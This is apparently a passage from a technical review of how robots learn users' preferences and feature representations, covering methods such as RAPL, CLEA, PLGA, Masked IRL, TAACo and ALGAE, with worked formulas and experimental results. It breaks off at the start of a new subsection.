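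The standard remedy is to learn a reward directly from people's preferences, as with language models, but this takes a lot of human feedback. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that collecting 200 rankings for one task on a real robot took about a day. RAPL uses all the feedback to train the encoder and computes the reward with a fixed formula.

Its definition of alignment also differs from ψ, which compares the robot's numbers with the person's feature values. It describes a representation by all the video triplets in which that representation places the first video closer to the second than to the third. Two representations are aligned to the extent that they agree on these triplets. A designer can ask people for a sample of these judgements.

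In practice, the person ranks three videos from best to worst. RAPL treats the best, i, as the anchor and assumes that the second, j, is more similar to it than the third, k. Fine-tuning makes these rankings likely under the model

P(j is closer to i than k is) = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k)))

where d is the cost of matching one video to another. The assumption is safe if "similar" means similar in reward, because the best video's reward is always closer to the second's than to the third's. It is less safe for the features behind the reward. The best video might show an upright mug kept away from the laptop, the second a tilted mug kept equally far away, and the third an upright mug over the keyboard. Training on this ranking pulls the upright and tilted mugs together, which suits this user's present preference but may not suit a later one.

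### Matching a behaviour to a preferred video

The matching cost d comes from optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Each of a video's T frames carries a weight of 1/T. A transport plan μ specifies how much of the weight of each frame t in one video goes to each frame t′ in the other, and every frame's weight must be used up exactly. The best plan, μ*, minimises the total cost

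Σ c(φ(o_t), φ(o′_t′)) · μ_t,t′

where c measures how different two encoded frames are. (The method adds a term that makes the best plan quicker to compute.) The same plan then gives a reward for each frame of the robot's behaviour, compared with a video the person likes:

r(o_t) = −Σ c(φ(o_t), φ(o′_t′)) · μ*_t,t′, summed over the frames t′ of the preferred video.

Suppose both videos have two frames, so each frame has a weight of 0.5. The robot's first frame has a matching cost of 0.1 with the preferred video's first frame and 0.9 with its second. For the robot's second frame, the costs are 0.8 and 0.2. Matching the frames in order has a total cost of 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, while matching them in reverse has a total cost of 0.85. The formula uses the lower-cost plan, so the robot's frames receive rewards of −0.05 and −0.10. Now suppose the robot's second frame shows the mug above the laptop.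 If the encoder represents this and the frame's matching cost is 0.9 with either preferred frame, its reward is −0.45. If the encoder leaves out the laptop, the reward is still −0.10, so the quality of the reward depends on the representation.

The plan matches frames without regard to their order. A video played backwards matches the original perfectly, so this reward can't capture a preference about order unless the individual frames show the order.

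### How much feedback RAPL saves

Tian and colleagues began with simulated people who ranked 150 triplets. In a simple two-dimensional world, a robot had two tasks: pushing objects to a goal while avoiding a forbidden zone, and pushing two objects together instead of one at a time. With RAPL's reward, it succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on the first task and 60 per cent on the second, roughly as well as with the true reward. A reward learned directly from the same rankings also did fairly well on these tasks.

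It did much worse with a simulated Franka arm that had to push objects together on a table. RAPL reached about 70 per cent success, while none of the alternatives got much above 10 per cent. Several of these used RAPL's transport formula with other encoders, so the difference came from the representation. RAPL's success fell gradually with fewer rankings, to about 65 per cent with 100, 58 per cent with 50 and 45 per cent with 25. Direct reward learning improved only slightly with 300 rankings. Maps of what influenced each network may explain the gap, as they show that the directly trained network responded to the arm and the background, while RAPL's responded to the objects and the goal.

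However, RAPL used information that a directly learned reward doesn't. Its reward also needs preferred videos to match against, and the simulations supplied ten expert demonstrations for this. The policies also received exact positions as input, so the tests measured the quality of the visual reward but not the difficulty of acting from images.

An encoder that responds to the objects rather than the look of the robot's body should still work when the body changes. Tian and colleagues trained RAPL on videos of the Franka arm and applied the reward, without further training, to a different arm, a Kuka. The average rank correlation with the true reward was 0.47 for RAPL's reward and 0.31 for the directly learned one, and the Kuka learned the task about as well from RAPL's reward as from the true one. In the two-dimensional world, success at pushing objects together rose from about 60 to 80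 per cent when the reward learned on a short pusher was applied to a longer one better suited to the task.

In the 2024 experiments, a real Franka arm began with a policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task, which included both liked and disliked ways of doing it. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by the handle, hold a bag of chips by its edges, and pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl. RAPL learned from 20 real rankings per task and then produced 200 artificial ones. The robot used these to adjust its policy with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred actions more likely without reinforcement learning. A user judged the resulting behaviour as good or bad in 15 set-ups per task.

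| Share of behaviour judged good | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward learning, 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward learning, 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 rankings labelled by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With 15 set-ups, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so RAPL's lead over learning from 100 hand-labelled rankings on two tasks means little. Its lead over direct learning from the same 20 rankings is large on all three tasks. The original policy already completed these tasks in several ways, some of which the user liked, so RAPL only had to select among existing behaviours.

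### Learning from what people try out

Similarity queries and rankings both require extra work from people before they get a robot they like. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) instead collected training data while people customised a robot for themselves. Their method, CLEA, uses the difference between the options people try and those they pass over.

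Twenty-five participants designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find objects in a room. The signals had to show whether the robot was idle, searching, carrying an object, or in need of help to fetch one. Each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement, chosen from databases of 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 movements. An interface showed up to 100 options at a time, and participants could test any on the robot.

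CLEA puts the tested options in one group and the ignored options in another. It forms triplets by drawing two options from one group and one from the other, then trains an embedding on them with the same kind of loss as SIRL. Participants tested an option about every 9 seconds, whereas choosing a favourite from three options took 27 seconds. They averaged 73 tests each. Because each tested option contrasts with many ignored ones, a few minutes of browsing produces many triplets.

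But the labels are rougher than SIRL's. Two sounds that caught someone's attention needn't be similar, and a person may ignore an option because they never looked at it properly. People also tested options out of curiosity, including some that had little to do with the signal they were designing. Dennler and colleagues argue that these tests still carry information about what other users might like.

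To check this, they had 42 new people rank signals, then used 70 per cent of each person's data to learn a reward and the rest to test it. For videos and sounds, the most accurate embedding combined CLEA with an autoencoder. For head movements, that combination tied with CLEA alone and with a random network. The researchers also fitted simple linear rewards to embeddings of five sizes, from 8 to 128 numbers, for each of the three kinds of signal. CLEA combined with one of two kinds of autoencoder did best in 12 of these 15 comparisons, and CLEA alone did best in one, so a designer would have to test which combination suits the data.

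Head gestures for fear and excitement can have almost the same joint angles, so an autoencoder places them close together, although people interpret them very differently. CLEA can use human data to separate them if people try one and ignore the other. The method works best while a robot is unfamiliar, since people who have already found the signals they like have less reason to explore. It also needs behaviours that people can judge quickly, and an arm's movements are harder to judge quickly than a picture or a short sound.

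### Choosing which behaviours to show

Once the robot has an embedding, it must still learn each person's reward, and the options it shows affect both how quickly it learns and how the person experiences the process. A common strategy is to maximise information gain, the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty. The robot then shows options that have equal estimated reward but otherwise differ as much as possible. If it has correctly learned that the user cares only about distance from the laptop, it will show paths that are equally close to the laptop and vary in everything else. The user therefore sees no improvement, even though the robot's estimate may be excellent.

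An evolution strategy called CMA-ES does the reverse. It samples options around its current best estimate and moves that estimate towards the options the user ranks highly. The options improve, but they also become so alike that people struggle to rank them.

*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a method called CMA-ES-IG. The robot samples many points around its current best guess, groups them into as many clusters as it has options to show, and shows the centre of each cluster. The options therefore improve over time while staying different enough to tell apart. An earlier version, in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), selected the sampled options with the highest information gain instead of using clusters. Neither version changes the representation, so neither can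 add a feature that the embedding lacks.

In simulations with 100 users who each ranked four options 30 times, the best method depended on the size of the embedding. The researchers scored each method by how closely its estimated reward weights matched the true ones, on average over the session, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Numbers in the embedding | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
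| 4 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

CMA-ES-IG showed users better options at every size. At 32 dimensions, it took about 5 milliseconds to choose a query, while information gain took more than 6 seconds. Dennler, Shi and colleagues conclude that it was at most 0.03 less accurate than the alternatives on four simulated design and control tasks with four-number embeddings. But in their averages for designing a robot's voice, CMA-ES-IG scored 0.05 lower than information gain (0.80 compared with 0.85).

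Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then used all three methods to teach a JACO arm to hand them objects and a tabletop robot called Blossom to express emotions. They rated CMA-ES-IG as more responsive to their input than either alternative, and easier to use than CMA-ES. They also ranked the methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), and CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.48, ahead of CMA-ES at 0.89 and information gain at 0.63. People liked information gain least even though it had been the most accurate method in simulation for embeddings as small as the ones in this study, which had four and six numbers. The study measured people's impressions but not how accurately each method learned their preferences, so the method they liked most may not have been the most accurate.

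### One representation for many people

Learning an embedding from hundreds of answers is more reasonable if many people contribute the answers. To test this, Bobu, Liu and colleagues trained SIRL on nine of their ten participants and used the embedding to learn the tenth person's preferences, repeating this for each participant. Accuracy was almost the same as when the person had contributed, and still better than with a random network (F(1,18) = 4.75, p = 0.043). CLEA's embeddings also carried over to 42 people who had not helped train them. The SIRL result is weaker evidence because all ten participants were given the same briefing. People who care about different things at home may not share an embedding so easily.

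SIRL and CLEA each use one embedding for everyone and learn a separate reward for each person. Of the ways to cover several people described earlier, this is the closest to representing the union of everyone's features. Bobu and colleagues point out in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that people may also observe different things, so a shared representation has to cover everything any of them can perceive.

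However, pooling people's answers may not produce a representation that contains all the features they care about. Suppose one person groups path A with B, and another groups A with C. With A as the anchor and a margin of 1, the first answer adds max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + 1, 0) to the loss, and the second adds the same expression with B and C swapped. The two terms add up to at least 2 for any embedding, so no embedding can fully satisfy both answers. If most users judge by laptop distance and a few judge by noise, training will favour the majority.

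Even with a shared embedding, a separate reward for every user may be impractical. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, point out that each user supplies few answers, some of them mistaken, and that a company may have to validate every policy it deploys. In the United States, for example, powered exoskeletons for medical use are regulated devices that require software validation and clinical evaluation. The paper's method, PREC, has one encoder for all users and one reward decoder for each of K groups of users, where the company chooses K.

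The encoder learns from everyone's trajectories, without using their preferences, by predicting how each action will change the robot's state. PREC then keeps the encoder fixed and alternates between assigning each user to the decoder that best explains their "good" and "bad" labels and retraining each decoder mainly on its own users. It gives everyone else's labels a small weight so that a decoder with few users doesn't overfit. For example, if a user's three labels have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 under one decoder (a product of about 0.50) and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 under another (a product of 0.12), the user joins the first decoder's group.

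Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots, with 30 scripted users who each labelled 50 or 100 short segments. The users differed in how they weighted three features, such as stable posture, regular gait and energy efficiency. With three or five groups, PREC achieved higher average satisfaction than either a single shared policy or a separate model for each user, and it also did better for the least satisfied 30 per cent of users. These advantages largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16 or 28 per cent of the labels. A single model has to reconcile conflicting preferences, and a separate model for each user has too few labels to learn from. With plentiful data, individual models might well do better.

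PREC has not yet been tried with real people or physical robots. Its scripted users all judged by the same three features, and the groups differed in how they weighted them, which is the easiest case for a shared encoder. Because the encoder learns only to predict movement, its training does not favour features that matter to people but have little effect on how the robot moves, such as whether there is a laptop under the mug.

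## Using language models to decide which features matter

A language model trained on enough text can guess that a robot shouldn't carry a full mug over a laptop before the user has given any demonstrations or answered any questions. Several methods use such guesses to choose a robot's representation. The user gives an instruction, and the language model picks out the parts of the scene that matter for it.

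### Masking what the instruction doesn't need

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes language-guided abstraction (LGA), a method for producing a state abstraction, which is a reduced description of the scene that keeps only what seems relevant to the task. First, a captioner turns the camera image into a text list of objects and their properties. A language model then uses the instruction to select the relevant features from the list. Finally, the robot turns the selection back into an image in which the pixels of relevant objects are 1 and all others are 0.

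The robot learns from these masked images by behavioural cloning. Training minimises

L = average of ‖π(f(s, ℓ)) − a‖²

where s is the original image, ℓ is the instruction, f stands for the three steps above, and a is the person's action. The policy π never receives the instruction itself, which affects it only through the mask. A policy that has learned to fetch whatever the mask shows can therefore handle a request it has never met, as long as the language model selects the right object. The demonstrations still supply what is hard to put into words, such as how fast to move or how far to rotate something.

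Most of the tests used a simulated arm above a table, with 29 types of object in 81 colours and textures. GPT-4 answered yes or no to whether each type and each colour or texture could fit the object in the instruction. The 13 tasks included bringing "something to drink water out of" and sweeping up a block without touching a pan. One competing policy learned from the raw image and the instruction, with noise added to its demonstrations to make it more robust. Another also received the outlines of all the objects. With 10 to 50 demonstrations per task, LGA succeeded more often than either. Since the second policy had the outlines too, LGA's advantage seems to come from identifying which objects matter.

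LGA also performed better than raw-image imitation when objects changed colour or an extra object appeared. In another test, the policies were trained on scenes containing either a tomato or an apple, then tested on scenes containing both. LGA did better on the familiar requests and on "Bring me a fruit", a request that was absent from training.

People can also select the features by hand. Peng and colleagues had 18 participants list the relevant features, once from scratch and once by editing GPT-4's list. Editing took significantly less time (p < 0.001), and the resulting policies were about as good. Some of GPT-4's lists needed editing. For "a vowel that has multiple colors on it", it included plain yellow and plain dark green. Other answers are harder to mark right or wrong, such as pans, which the researchers' own answer key includes among things to drink water out of.

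The simulator supplied perfect outlines and names for every object, which a real camera doesn't. The team then moved to Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. They gave one demonstration of fetching fruit and one of throwing away a drink, then changed the target and added distractors. They describe the robot as consistently successful and attribute most of its failures to captioning. In a typical failure, the vision software found an object but couldn't describe it properly.

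Captioning errors are serious in this design because the language model can select only from the captioner's list. If the captioner misses the laptop, the mask removes it, whereas a policy that learns from raw images still receives the laptop's pixels. Giving the policy the original image alongside the mask reduces this risk. In the simulated tests with changed colours and extra objects, that version of LGA also did better than raw-image imitation.

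### When the instruction leaves something out

LGA chooses features from the instruction, so it misses the unstated preference of the cautious user described earlier, who says "throw away the can" but also wants the robot to avoid electronics. Users could try to state every preference, but they would have to think of them all. Li and colleagues also found that current vision-language-action models struggle to follow stated preferences without further training.

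The robot could instead use a language model to guess what else the user cares about, but a cluttered room allows an enormous number of guesses. Preference-conditioned language-guided abstraction, or PLGA, uses the demonstrations to narrow them down. Peng and colleagues reason that if a person behaves differently in two scenes that look the same after masking, the mask has probably removed something the person cares about.

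Suppose a person steers the robot to the bin straight across a shirt on the floor in one demonstration, and around a drill on the floor in another. LGA keeps only the can and the bin in both scenes. PLGA looks for pairs of demonstrations like these, in which the abstractions are identical but the squared distance between the trajectories exceeds a threshold, set at 0.2 in the experiments.

PLGA then prompts GPT-4 with the instruction, the features the two scenes share, the features that differ, and the fact that the person behaved differently. GPT-4 returns a short list of possible preferences, with probabilities that add up to 1. If one is clearly the most likely, the robot adopts it and queries GPT-4 again about which features matter, this time including the preference in the prompt. With "avoid electronics" as the preference, the new mask keeps the drill and would also keep a laptop in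 a later scene.

To decide whether one preference stands out, PLGA computes the entropy of the probabilities:

H = −Σ p · log p

Three possible preferences with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.64, using natural logarithms, while four equally likely preferences have an entropy of 1.39. The robot asks the person to describe the preference in words when the entropy is above a threshold of 1.0.

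Entropy measures how widely GPT-4 spreads probability across possible preferences, so it can be low even when GPT-4 favors the wrong one. "Avoid electronics", "avoid tools" and "avoid things that could hurt someone" all explain the detour around the drill. If GPT-4 gave "avoid tools" a probability of 0.8, the robot would not ask for clarification, and its mask would leave out the laptop. More pairs of demonstrations could rule out some of these explanations, but Peng and colleagues did not design PLGA to refine a preference over repeated interactions.

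The query to GPT-4 also includes only the fact that the two paths differed, not how they differed, so a detour of ten centimetres produces the same query as one of two metres. PLGA can therefore identify that the laptop matters, but it has to learn from the demonstrations what distance the user wants.

### How well PLGA works

Peng and colleagues first tested PLGA on nine simulated scenarios with preferences that most people would share. For example, the arm had to pick up a tomato (only a ripe one), put an object down (but not on electronics), or sweep food into a sink (without crossing a hot stove). The instructions left out the conditions in brackets. Each scenario had 20 demonstrations, half with the feature that mattered and half without. The demonstrations covered only some cases, such as red tomatoes but not dark red ones, so the policy had to generalise.

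PLGA tended to succeed more often than LGA and raw-image imitation, but the gain was statistically significant in only four of the nine scenarios. With five test scenes per scenario, the study could easily have missed real gains in the other five scenarios. The researchers say the results only "softly" support their hypothesis.

The researchers then tested personal preferences, such as a favourite food, a preferred serving dish, or a kind of object to avoid. GPT-4's entropy was significantly higher for these than for the generic preferences (t(10) = −3.49, p = 0.005), so it tended to spread its guesses when it had little information. The researchers chose the threshold of 1.0 using this comparison, and other tasks might need a different one.

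Twelve people then described their preferences in words for six scenarios, such as having guests over for dinner. In a second condition, they edited the list of relevant features directly. They found describing a preference less mentally demanding than editing the list (p < 0.05), and much less frustrating and effortful (both p < 0.001). Their ratings of how well they had done did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.14). As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, it is no surprise that people would rather write a sentence than check a long list.

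Policies trained with the participants' descriptions also succeeded significantly more often than LGA without human input, with the participants' own edited lists as the ground truth. This is good evidence that asking helps when a preference is personal, but weaker evidence that the robot can detect when it should ask, since every participant gave a description.

The Spot robot learned to "throw away the can" from the demonstrations with the shirt and the drill. In the test, those objects were replaced with a pair of trousers and a laptop, and Spot walked across the trousers but avoided the laptop. GPT-4 had inferred from its general knowledge that Spot should avoid laptops as well as drills, which was correct because the researchers had assumed a user who avoids electronics. For a user who avoids tools, going around the laptop would have been a mistake. As with LGA, most of the failures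 on the real robot came from captioning.

### Teaching a reward what to ignore

LGA and PLGA mask images and train a policy. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn a reward function. In the paper, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe each state, including the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of the objects and the person. A single neural network takes the state and an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and outputs a reward, so it can be used for many preferences.

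With few demonstrations, a network like this may latch onto the wrong numbers. To prevent that, GPT-4o reads the instruction and produces a relevance mask m, with a 1 for each number that matters and a 0 for each number that doesn't. Training then adds a masking loss to the usual loss for fitting the demonstrations:

L_mask = Σ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|, summed over the 19 numbers and all the demonstrated states

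Here r is the reward under the given instruction. The method adds random noise to each number in turn and penalises any change in the reward if the mask marks that number as irrelevant.

Suppose the table happened to be low in most demonstrations, and the network learned a weight of −0.5 on table height. Raising the table by 0.4 changes the reward by 0.2, which adds 0.2 to the loss. The network can avoid this penalty by shrinking the weight towards zero. Moving the laptop also changes the reward, but adds nothing to the loss because the mask marks the laptop's position as relevant.

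A simpler method would set the irrelevant numbers to zero before the network receives them. But if GPT-4o left out the laptop by mistake, the network could never learn about it. A masking loss keeps the laptop's position in the input, so the demonstrations can outweigh the penalty if they depend on that position strongly enough.

To test this, Hwang and colleagues simulated people with different preferences about where a robot should hold a mug. For each of four things (the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face), a simulated person wanted the mug near it, wanted the mug far from it, or didn't care. They could also have either of two opposite preferences about the mug's orientation, or none. Excluding the person who cares about nothing, this gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 combinations. The researchers measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two new trajectories. A network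 that received the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's masks, while Masked IRL outperformed the unmasked network with both kinds of mask.

### Clarifying vague instructions

People also leave words out of instructions. Someone might say "Stay away" without saying from what, or just "Table". Masked IRL gives GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. If the shortest path passes over a laptop but the demonstration bends away from it, GPT-5 can infer that the instruction means "Stay away from the laptop".

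GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4 per cent of the time across six simple preferences, each about one object. The next table compares GPT-4o's masks for three versions of the instructions. Precision is the share of the numbers marked relevant that actually were, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that the mask kept. F1 combines the two.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
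|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Clarification improved the masks overall because they kept fewer irrelevant numbers. But recall fell slightly, probably because a wrong clarification can drop the object that mattered, which is worse for the laptop's owner than keeping irrelevant numbers.

Masked IRL with clarified instructions scored 21.4 per cent higher than the unmasked network with vague instructions on preferences that were not in the training data. This comparison changes both the mask and the instructions, and the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so the figure probably overstates the improvement a user would get from a single round.

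Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on a real Franka arm without further fine-tuning, using 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by guiding the arm. They measured how much worse the trajectory chosen using each learned reward was than the best one available. Compared with the unmasked network, perfect masks reduced this shortfall by 59.4 per cent, while GPT-4o's masks reduced it by 44.8 per cent because they contained errors.

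Masked IRL handles vague instructions better than instructions that leave out a preference entirely. In the simulations, the instructions described the features in the person's reward. A real user might say "Stay away from the laptop" and assume that the mug should stay upright. A faithful mask for that instruction leaves out the mug's orientation, so the masking loss trains the reward to ignore tilt, even if the user held the mug level in every demonstration. Clarification is unlikely to fix this, because GPT-5 is prompted to keep the original wording and fill in what is missing from it. PLGA's comparison of demonstrations is better suited to unspoken preferences, as long as some pair of demonstrations reveals them.

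*TransMASK* (2026) learns its mask from the demonstrations without a language model, using the gradients of the imitation loss to estimate which parts of the state the expert relied on. In principle, this could capture a preference that nobody put into words. However, when the laptop and a window always appear together, the method has no outside knowledge to help it tell which one mattered.

### Describing tasks by abstract concepts

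Masks work at the level of objects, which becomes awkward when a preference covers a whole household. In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) interviewed five older adults about 173 household tasks. For each task, the robot could do it now, do it later, remind the person to do it, or leave it alone. Expressing the answers as explicit rules would have taken an average of 76.5 rules per 100 scenarios, or close to one per scenario.

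The participants also disagreed a great deal. Their average pairwise agreement was 0.23 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One person was happy for the robot to mix cake batter because it could follow a recipe, while another refused because they were particular about cooking.

The reasons people gave varied much less than the tasks did. They included noise, fragile objects, boring chores, and things that could hurt someone. Patel and Chernova therefore built a system called TAACo, which describes every task using abstract concepts like these. GPT-4 rates from 1 to 10 how well each part of the task (the action, the wider activity, the objects and the locations) fits each concept. A small network trained only on one user's feedback then uses these ratings, along with facts such as whether anyone is asleep, to predict what that user wants.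 Users can add concepts in their own words, and each participant ended up with between 23 and 27.

The concepts let feedback on one task carry over to another. If someone tells the robot not to vacuum during their nap because it's too loud, the robot can also put off stacking the pots without a separate rule for that.

After feedback on 40 tasks, TAACo predicted 71 per cent of the participants' choices on new tasks. A system that stored explicit rules predicted about 46 per cent, and most of its correct answers came from a default of doing the task immediately, because few of its learned rules applied to new tasks. TAACo was also 16 per cent more accurate than GPT-4 prompted with the same feedback. When Patel and Chernova replaced the concepts with ordinary language embeddings of the task descriptions, accuracy fell to 58.5 per cent, so the concepts contributed a good deal. TAACo's mistakes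 were also less risky than those of the alternatives. It performed a task the user had ruled out 9 per cent of the time, and more often skipped one it should have done.

TAACo was trained partly on people's explanations. Without them, its accuracy fell to 64.4 per cent, and the share of its correct predictions that came with the right reason fell from 73.6 to 26.4 per cent. Anyone inspecting the version trained without explanations would often have seen a correct decision with the wrong reason, which would make it hard to know whether to trust its next decision.

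Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, take a similar approach but don't ask for feedback. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, rates tasks on 15 physical and mental demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down and remembering things. A simple classifier then compares the tasks people do themselves with the ones they hand to the robot. If a user had asked for help mainly with high shelves and then said "help me with the laundry", the robot usually offered to take down a piece of clothing from the top of the dryer. For a user who had avoided bending, it offered to pick up a sock instead.

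In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of the robot's top two suggestions both fitted the user's pattern and helped with the laundry. Without the user-specific score, neither suggestion involved reaching in seven of ten trials for the user who avoided reaching, and neither involved lifting in six of ten trials for the user who avoided lifting. Aliasghari and Nejat staged these patterns themselves, so the result shows that the system can detect a clear pattern, but not that real users have such clear patterns. The robot took about a minute to generate its suggestions.

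### Does the model's common sense match the user's?

All these methods except *TransMASK* assume that a language or vision-language model makes roughly the same associations as the user. TAACo's accuracy rose from 71 to 89 per cent when Patel and Chernova corrected GPT-4's ratings using the participants' own explanations. The corrections may also have hinted at which concept mattered in each case, so the mismatch between GPT-4 and the participants probably accounts for somewhat less than the full 18 points.

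Some of the mismatch came from GPT-4's errors. It rated a pot as involving an open flame, so the robot declined to put the pots away at all, when it should have waited until the user woke up. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But neither participant was wrong in the disagreement over cake batter. Patel and Chernova used the same ratings for everyone, so no rating of whether people are particular about mixing batter would have suited both participants.

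People differ in what they consider common sense, even for simple statements. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 2,046 people and 35 language models whether they agreed with everyday claims and whether they thought most other people would. They scored each person and model on how often they agreed with the majority and how well they predicted its opinion. Twenty-five of the models scored below the median person, and the best model scored higher than 64.5 per cent of people.

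These scores cover models up to GPT-5, and none of the statements involved a robot in a kitchen, so they are weak evidence of how well current models would do there. Variation among people is the more lasting problem. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". A model that predicted the majority perfectly would still be wrong about the other nine. Similarly, a language model could predict exactly how most people feel about mugs and laptops and still be wrong about its own user.

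In the robot studies, GPT-4 gave more confident answers about ripe tomatoes and hot stoves than about a stranger's favourite food. In TAACo's tests, GPT-4 did about as well as the personalised system when there was little feedback, but fell behind as feedback increased. A language model's guess is therefore most useful at the start, when the robot knows nothing else about the user. After that, the robot should give more weight to what the user does and says, including any corrections to the features.

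The harm from a language model's wrong guess depends on how the robot uses it. A hard mask can remove the laptop completely, and no number of demonstrations will bring it back. With a masking loss, the demonstrations can still outweigh the guess. With concept ratings, a user's feedback can change how much a concept counts but not the rating itself, so the robot will keep treating a pot as involving an open flame until somebody corrects the rating.

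Better vision would help with captioning errors, but the benefit depends on what designers train the vision system to notice. Zhang, Memmel and colleagues (2025) found in *PEEK* that the object detectors used by earlier masking methods often failed in cluttered scenes. They trained a vision-language model to mark the relevant parts of an image directly and to draw a path for the gripper. On real robots, this made two existing kinds of policy succeed 2 to 3.5 times as often in new settings.

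To collect enough training examples, Zhang and colleagues labelled robot videos automatically, counting a point as relevant if it moved significantly during the task. This works well for the mug and the gripper, which move, but a laptop that the arm avoids stays still, so the method would label it as background. The drawn path might still go around it if the people in the videos did, but the mask would hide the laptop from the policy, along with the reason for the detour.

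## Revising a robot's features from a person's corrections in words

People usually discover a language model's wrong guess about what matters when the robot acts on it. For example, when a robot arm carries a full mug over a phone, the phone's owner might say, "Not over my phone!" The owner has named the object that matters, which a push on the arm would not do. The robot then has to work out what is wrong with its features and how to fix them.

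Lee, Dennler and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, distinguish three ways a feature set can be wrong. A feature may be missing, as when the robot represents nothing about a laptop. A feature may be irrelevant, as when the robot adjusts its path because of a wooden bowl the user doesn't care about. Or a feature may be at the wrong level of generality, as when the robot keeps mugs away from laptops but the user wants them kept away from all electronics.

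A feature with the wrong level of generality is particularly hard to notice. If a laptop is the only electronic device in the room, distance from the laptop and distance from electronics always have the same value, so the robot behaves identically with either feature. Its behavior can differ only when someone brings in another device, such as a phone. A feature can also be too broad. Distance from metal objects would protect the laptop, but it would also make the robot avoid forks.

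### Proposing one missing feature at a time

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ALGAE, a method that automates the search for a missing feature. The person gives a few demonstrations but doesn't have to say anything, because a language model puts the missing feature into words.

The robot plans the best path it can with the features it has. It sends GPT-4o this path, labelled as incorrect, along with the person's demonstration, a description of the scene and the current feature list. GPT-4o names the one feature that best explains the difference between the path and the demonstration, and writes code to compute it. The robot adds the feature, refits its weights to the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, and plans again. If the new path is still too far from the demonstration, the robot repeats the cycle.

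Suppose a robot represents only path length, with a weight of −1. It plans the direct path, which has length 1.0 and spends 0.6 units of time above the laptop, but the person demonstrates a detour of length 1.3 around the laptop. GPT-4o might propose time above the laptop as the missing feature. The demonstration then gives some information about the new feature's weight, because the detour has the higher reward only if that weight is below −0.5.

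Peng and colleagues compared ALGAE with two simpler uses of GPT-4o. The first had GPT-4o list all the relevant features at once, without being given any paths. The second also had it choose the weights. The table shows scores for a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup to a new goal, from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best.

| What the person cares about | ALGAE | GPT-4o lists features | GPT-4o also sets weights | Learning from raw state | Random path |
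|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Keeping the cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Distance from person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Learning from the 97 raw numbers that describe each state did about as well as picking a path at random. Asking GPT-4o for everything at once worked better, but it tended to list many irrelevant features. ALGAE had a large lead on the laptop feature and none on distance from the person, although Peng and colleagues describe it as better on every feature. ALGAE beat the version in which GPT-4o sets the weights by more on a real Spot robot than in simulation. The room was cluttered, and GPT-4o on its own included the robot's position relative to every object in it.

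In these experiments, the robot decided when to stop by comparing its path with the demonstration on the true features, which a robot in a home wouldn't know. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the path instead. ALGAE also has no step for removing a feature, so a bad proposal stays on the list, and with few demonstrations the robot may give it a substantial weight. The prompt calls for a feature based on visible objects, which favours "distance from the laptop" over "distance from electronics".

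### Carrying an intent over to new objects

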